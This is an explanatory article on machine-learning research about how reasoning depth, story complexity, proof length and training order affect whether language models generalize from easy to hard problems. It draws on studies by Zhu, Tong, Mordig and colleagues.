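Depth is the number of events that affect the object in the question, and it runs from 1 to 10. The red ball question has a depth of three. Complexity runs from 1 to 6 and combines four settings. From the lowest level to the highest, the number of objects with their own chain of events rises from one to five, and the number of people rises from 5–8 to 18–25. People also appear in several chains more often, and objects are exchanged more often.

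### Fifteen ways to spend the same budget

Depth and complexity together form a grid of 60 cells. Zhu and colleagues pre-trained the model on 3.2 million stories from the eight easiest cells, with depths 1 to 4 and complexity 1 to 2. They then made 15 copies and trained each on a different selection of cells:

| Selection | Depths | Complexity levels | Cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training cells only | 1–4 | 1–2 | 8 |
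| Complexity only (four versions) | 1–4 | 2–3, 3–4, 5–6 or 1–6 | 8, 8, 8 or 24 |
| Depth only (four versions) | 4–6, 5–7, 8–10 or 1–10 | 1–2 | 6, 6, 6 or 20 |
| Both together (two versions) | 5–7 or 8–10 | 3–4 or 5–6 | 6 each |
| L-shaped | 1–4, and 5–10 | 1–6, and 1–2 | 36 |
| Deep and complex | 5–10 | 3–6 | 24 |
| All except the pre-training cells | 1–10 | 1–6 | 52 |
| All | 1–10 | 1–6 | 60 |

Every selection had 220,000 problems (140,000 deductive, 60,000 abductive, 10,000 inductive and 10,000 analogy), spread evenly over its cells. A selection of eight cells therefore had 27,500 problems per cell, while the full grid had about 3,700 per cell.

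A solution counts as correct only if the final answer and all the intermediate steps are right. The main measure is the gain in pass@128, the share of problems solved in at least one of 128 attempts. It is meant to show whether reinforcement learning enabled the model to find new solutions or only made it produce existing ones more often. On analogies, for example, the pre-trained model solved about 10% of problems in one attempt and 65% in 128. After most of the training runs, both figures were about 85%, so much of the gain in one-attempt accuracy came from solutions the model could already find.

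### Training on depth and complexity together

The L-shaped selection is the union of the widest depth-only and complexity-only selections. Training on it gave a pass@128 7.6 points higher than training on the complexity-only selection and 7.9 points higher than training on the depth-only selection. On deductive problems, the advantage was about 12 points over either one. On abductive problems, it was less than 2 points, which could be due to chance.

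Part of this advantage comes from wider coverage. The test used all 60 cells of the grid, and the L-shaped selection included 36 of them in training, compared with 20 for depth only and 24 for complexity only.

None of these three selections included the 24 cells that are both deep and complex, so results there are more informative. In the nearest of these cells, at depth 5 and complexity 3, training on the L-shaped selection raised deductive pass@128 from 64% to 79%. Across the whole grid, the model trained on that selection solved 55.9% of deductive problems in one attempt. The model trained on everything except the pre-training cells, including all 24 deep and complex ones, solved only slightly more, 56.3%. This suggests that a model can learn to handle long chains and crowded stories separately and then combine the two. The evidence is indirect, since the second model also had fewer problems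 per cell and may have lost some accuracy on the easiest ones.

### Gains outside the trained cells

For deductive, inductive and analogy problems, the average gain outside the trained cells was about 50% to 70% of the gain inside them. The average outside the trained cells includes some generalization from harder problems to easier ones. The 15 selections of training cells leave 622 combinations of a selection and an untrained cell, and in 176 of these, more than a quarter, the model had trained on problems at least as hard on both axes.

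For abductive problems, the average change outside the trained cells was negative. The results for individual selections suggest why:

| Trained cells | Untrained abductive cells | Change in pass@128 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training cells only | 48 | −0.7 points |
| Depths 1–4, complexity 5–6 | 48 | −4.8 points |
| Depths 8–10, complexity 1–2 | 48 | −4.8 points |
| L-shaped | 24 | −0.2 points (may be chance) |
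| Deep and complex | 30 | 0.0 points |
| All except the pre-training cells | 6 | −17.9 points |

The six cells in the last row are easy ones from pre-training, so the 17.9-point drop is forgetting rather than a failure to reach harder problems. The second and third rows probably include forgetting too, since those models also stopped practising the easiest problems. However, the model in the fifth row skipped the same easy problems without any overall loss.

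The first and fourth rows are the real tests of easy-to-hard generalization, because all their untrained cells are harder on at least one axis than the cells used in training. Training on easier abductive problems barely hurt performance there, but didn't improve it. Even models trained directly on the deepest abductive problems rarely solved them. At depth 10, the best of the 15 models found a correct abductive solution in 128 attempts only about 5% of the time, compared with about 35% for deductive problems.

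Larger models were also weaker on abductive problems. With the L-shaped selection, a model with 1.02 billion parameters solved 65.5% of deductive and 33.5% of abductive problems in one attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which was given three worked examples per problem, scored 83% and 27%. Some of GPT-5.4's gap between the two types may come from the strict scoring, which gives no credit for finding the missing event by a different route.

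### What survives if both axes lengthen the text

Zhu and colleagues did not hold token length constant across the grid or report the average length for each cell. They capped prompts and answers at 1,024 tokens each, which limits but does not remove the variation.

Each extra level of depth adds an event to the story and a step to the written solution, so input length, output length and step count all increase together. Extra complexity adds other people and events involving other objects. This lengthens the story and adds distractors, but it doesn't lengthen the solution, which still follows only one object.

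This affects the conclusions differently:

- **Training on both axes beats training on one.** All the models faced the same test problems, so the length of the test cannot explain the ranking. But the complexity-only model never practised deductive solutions of more than four steps, and the depth-only model never practised stories with more than two chains. Familiarity with long solutions and long stories could therefore explain the result without any skill at ignoring distractors.
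- **Abductive problems generalize worse than deductive ones.** Both kinds use the same stories, apart from one missing sentence, so input length is not the reason. However, abductive solutions are longer, because each step states the situation before and after an event. They also had less than half as many training problems.
- **Depth training helps deductive reasoning more than complexity training.** This conclusion is the weakest. One level of depth and one level of complexity add different amounts of text and work, and the budgets were equal in problems but not in tokens.

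A fairer comparison would use cells of similar length. For example, if every object has about as many events as the target, a story of depth 9 with one object and a story of depth 3 with three objects both have about nine events. Researchers could also pad easy stories with irrelevant family facts until they are as long as complex ones. The data and code are public, so they could at least count the tokens in each cell.

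### Proof depth and breadth

A longer written solution can itself cause failure. In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) tested this by training language models to judge whether statements in propositional logic are always true. Some models wrote a proof before the answer, and others answered directly. All were trained on statements with proofs up to the median length and tested on statements with longer proofs.

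Depth here is the number of different states that a fixed proof search passes through, including dead ends. Breadth is the number of different statements of a given size. The four sets of statements were:

- **Full:** all statements with up to five symbols for propositions (broad and shallow).
- **Implication:** statements that use only "if … then" (also broad and shallow).
- **Or:** statements such as "if p, then q or r or p", which are true if p reappears in the list (narrow and deeper).
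- **Pigeonhole:** statements about whether two pigeons must share a hole (narrow and deepest).

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Coder, using the 7-billion-parameter version on the pigeonhole set and the 32-billion-parameter version on the others. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on true and false statements. It is reported as a range for the models that wrote proofs because some of their outputs never reached an answer.

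| Set | Direct answer | With proof | Balanced, direct | Balanced, with proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 78.6% | 88.3% | 79.7% | 88–89% |
| Implication | 34.8% | 76.4% | 59.1% | 67–70% |
| Or | 100% | 96.6% | 100% | 96–97% |
| Pigeonhole | 83.4% | 36.6% | 90.5% | 34–59% |

Writing proofs helped on the broad, shallow sets and hurt on the narrow, deep ones, but the size of the benefit on the implication set is misleading. In that set, 99% of the training statements were true, compared with only 14% of the longer test statements. A model that had mostly learned to answer "true" would fail this test however well it could reason. With balanced accuracy, the advantage of writing proofs shrinks from about 42 points to at most about 10.

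On the pigeonhole set, the models that wrote proofs failed to reach an answer within about 32,000 tokens in 49% of cases. When they finished, they were right about 72% of the time. Most of their errors were therefore failures to finish, which depend partly on output length.

The direct models' success on the deep sets is also weaker evidence of reasoning than it looks. In the "or" set, a model only has to check whether one name appears twice. The proof search takes many steps to do this, but attention can compare all the names at once.

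Tong and colleagues made the 51,000 statements in the pigeonhole set by placing brackets differently in just 36 sets of conditions, an average of about 1,400 versions of each. Moving the brackets can change the length of the proof search but never the answer. If short-proof and long-proof versions of the same conditions fell on opposite sides of the split, a direct model could recognise the conditions and repeat the answer.

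Tong and colleagues also tested whether the difference came from the amount of training text. They started from models that already wrote proofs, then trained one copy to answer directly and another to continue writing proofs, with about the same number of additional target tokens. The pattern remained. On the full set, median accuracy was 69% for direct answers and 82% with proofs. On the pigeonhole set, where they used a much smaller model, it was 48% for direct answers and 2% with proofs. This control equalises the amount of additional training text but not the length of the proofs in the test, and they acknowledge that the sets also differ in syntax and vocabulary.

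A simpler task comes closer to holding length constant. Given several separate chains of symbols, a one-layer transformer must predict whether one symbol leads to another. The two symbols are close together in the training pairs and further apart in the test pairs. In the version with a written trace, the model first lists the whole chain containing the second symbol, so the sequence is equally long whatever the distance. It then only has to check whether the first symbol is in the list. Because the model has no position encoding, a distant pair looks the same as a close one with its symbols rearranged. With the trace, accuracy on the distant pairs stayed high however many chains there were, whereas the accuracy of direct answers fell roughly with the square of the number of chains.

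With traces, the required width grew faster with chain length, because longer chains diluted the one repeated symbol that mattered. To handle chains twice as long, the direct model needed to be about twice as wide, and the model with traces about four times as wide.

### The order of training problems

If easy problems teach skills that hard ones need, it might help to train on the easy ones first. Zhu and colleagues tested this on their grid by dividing the same training cells into three stages of increasing difficulty. Mixing all the cells throughout training gave better results:

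| Axis | Advantage of mixing over easy-to-hard, one attempt | The same, 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | 3.7 points | 3.2 points |
| Depth | 6.1 points | 6.8 points |

Using more stages, each with a narrower range of difficulty, made the results worse. Going from hard to easy also did worse than mixing, but by less (2.0 points for complexity and 4.3 for depth). Models kept more of their gains on the problems they trained on last, whether hard or easy, so Zhu and colleagues attribute the worse results to forgetting. Repeating some earlier problems in later stages mainly helped on the easier cells, which supports this explanation.

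Both schedules used the same cells, so problem length cannot explain the differences. But there was only one training run of each kind, so the differences may be partly due to chance.

Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, compared five schedules on larger models that already knew ordinary language. They used three kinds of problem:

- **Arithmetic chains:** Ann has 12 shells and gets 5 more, which gives her 3 more than Ben. How many does Ben have? Training used 1 to 5 steps and testing went up to 18.
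- **Sums:** Several people each have some shells. How many do they have altogether? Training used 2 to 10 people and testing went up to 19.
- **Knights and knaves:** Knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie, and the model must work out who is which. Training used 3 to 6 people and testing went up to 10.

No schedule was consistently better than random order, with either reinforcement learning or training on written solutions. The table gives accuracy on the hardest arithmetic problems before and after reinforcement learning:

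| Problem | Model | Before | Random order | Easy to hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chains of 11–18 steps | Llama 3.2, 1B | 3% | 27% | 28% |
| Chains of 11–18 steps | Llama 3.2, 3B | 44% | 87% | 87% |
| Sums over 16–19 people | Llama 3.2, 1B | 0% | 53% | 52% |
| Sums over 16–19 people | Llama 3.2, 3B | 10% | 87% | 85% |

Unlike the small story model, these models did not forget the easiest arithmetic problems while training on harder ones. Their much broader earlier training may explain the difference, though neither study tests this.

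The more important result for easy-to-hard generalization is that training the 3-billion-parameter model on chains of at most five steps almost doubled its accuracy on chains of 11 to 18 steps. Mordig and colleagues did not separate difficulty from prompt length, which grew steadily with the number of steps, but this matters less than it would if the model had failed, because it improved despite the longer prompts. The model may still have learned mainly to use existing arithmetic skills more carefully, since its accuracy on simple sums rose just as sharply.

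If the 3-billion-parameter model trained in random order had kept the per-step accuracy implied by its five-step results, it would have scored 96% on ten-step problems. It scored 94%. The same calculation gives 81% for the 1-billion-parameter model, which scored only 60%. Errors compounding at a constant rate can therefore explain most of the larger model's decline up to ten steps, but the smaller model also became less accurate per step as the problems grew.
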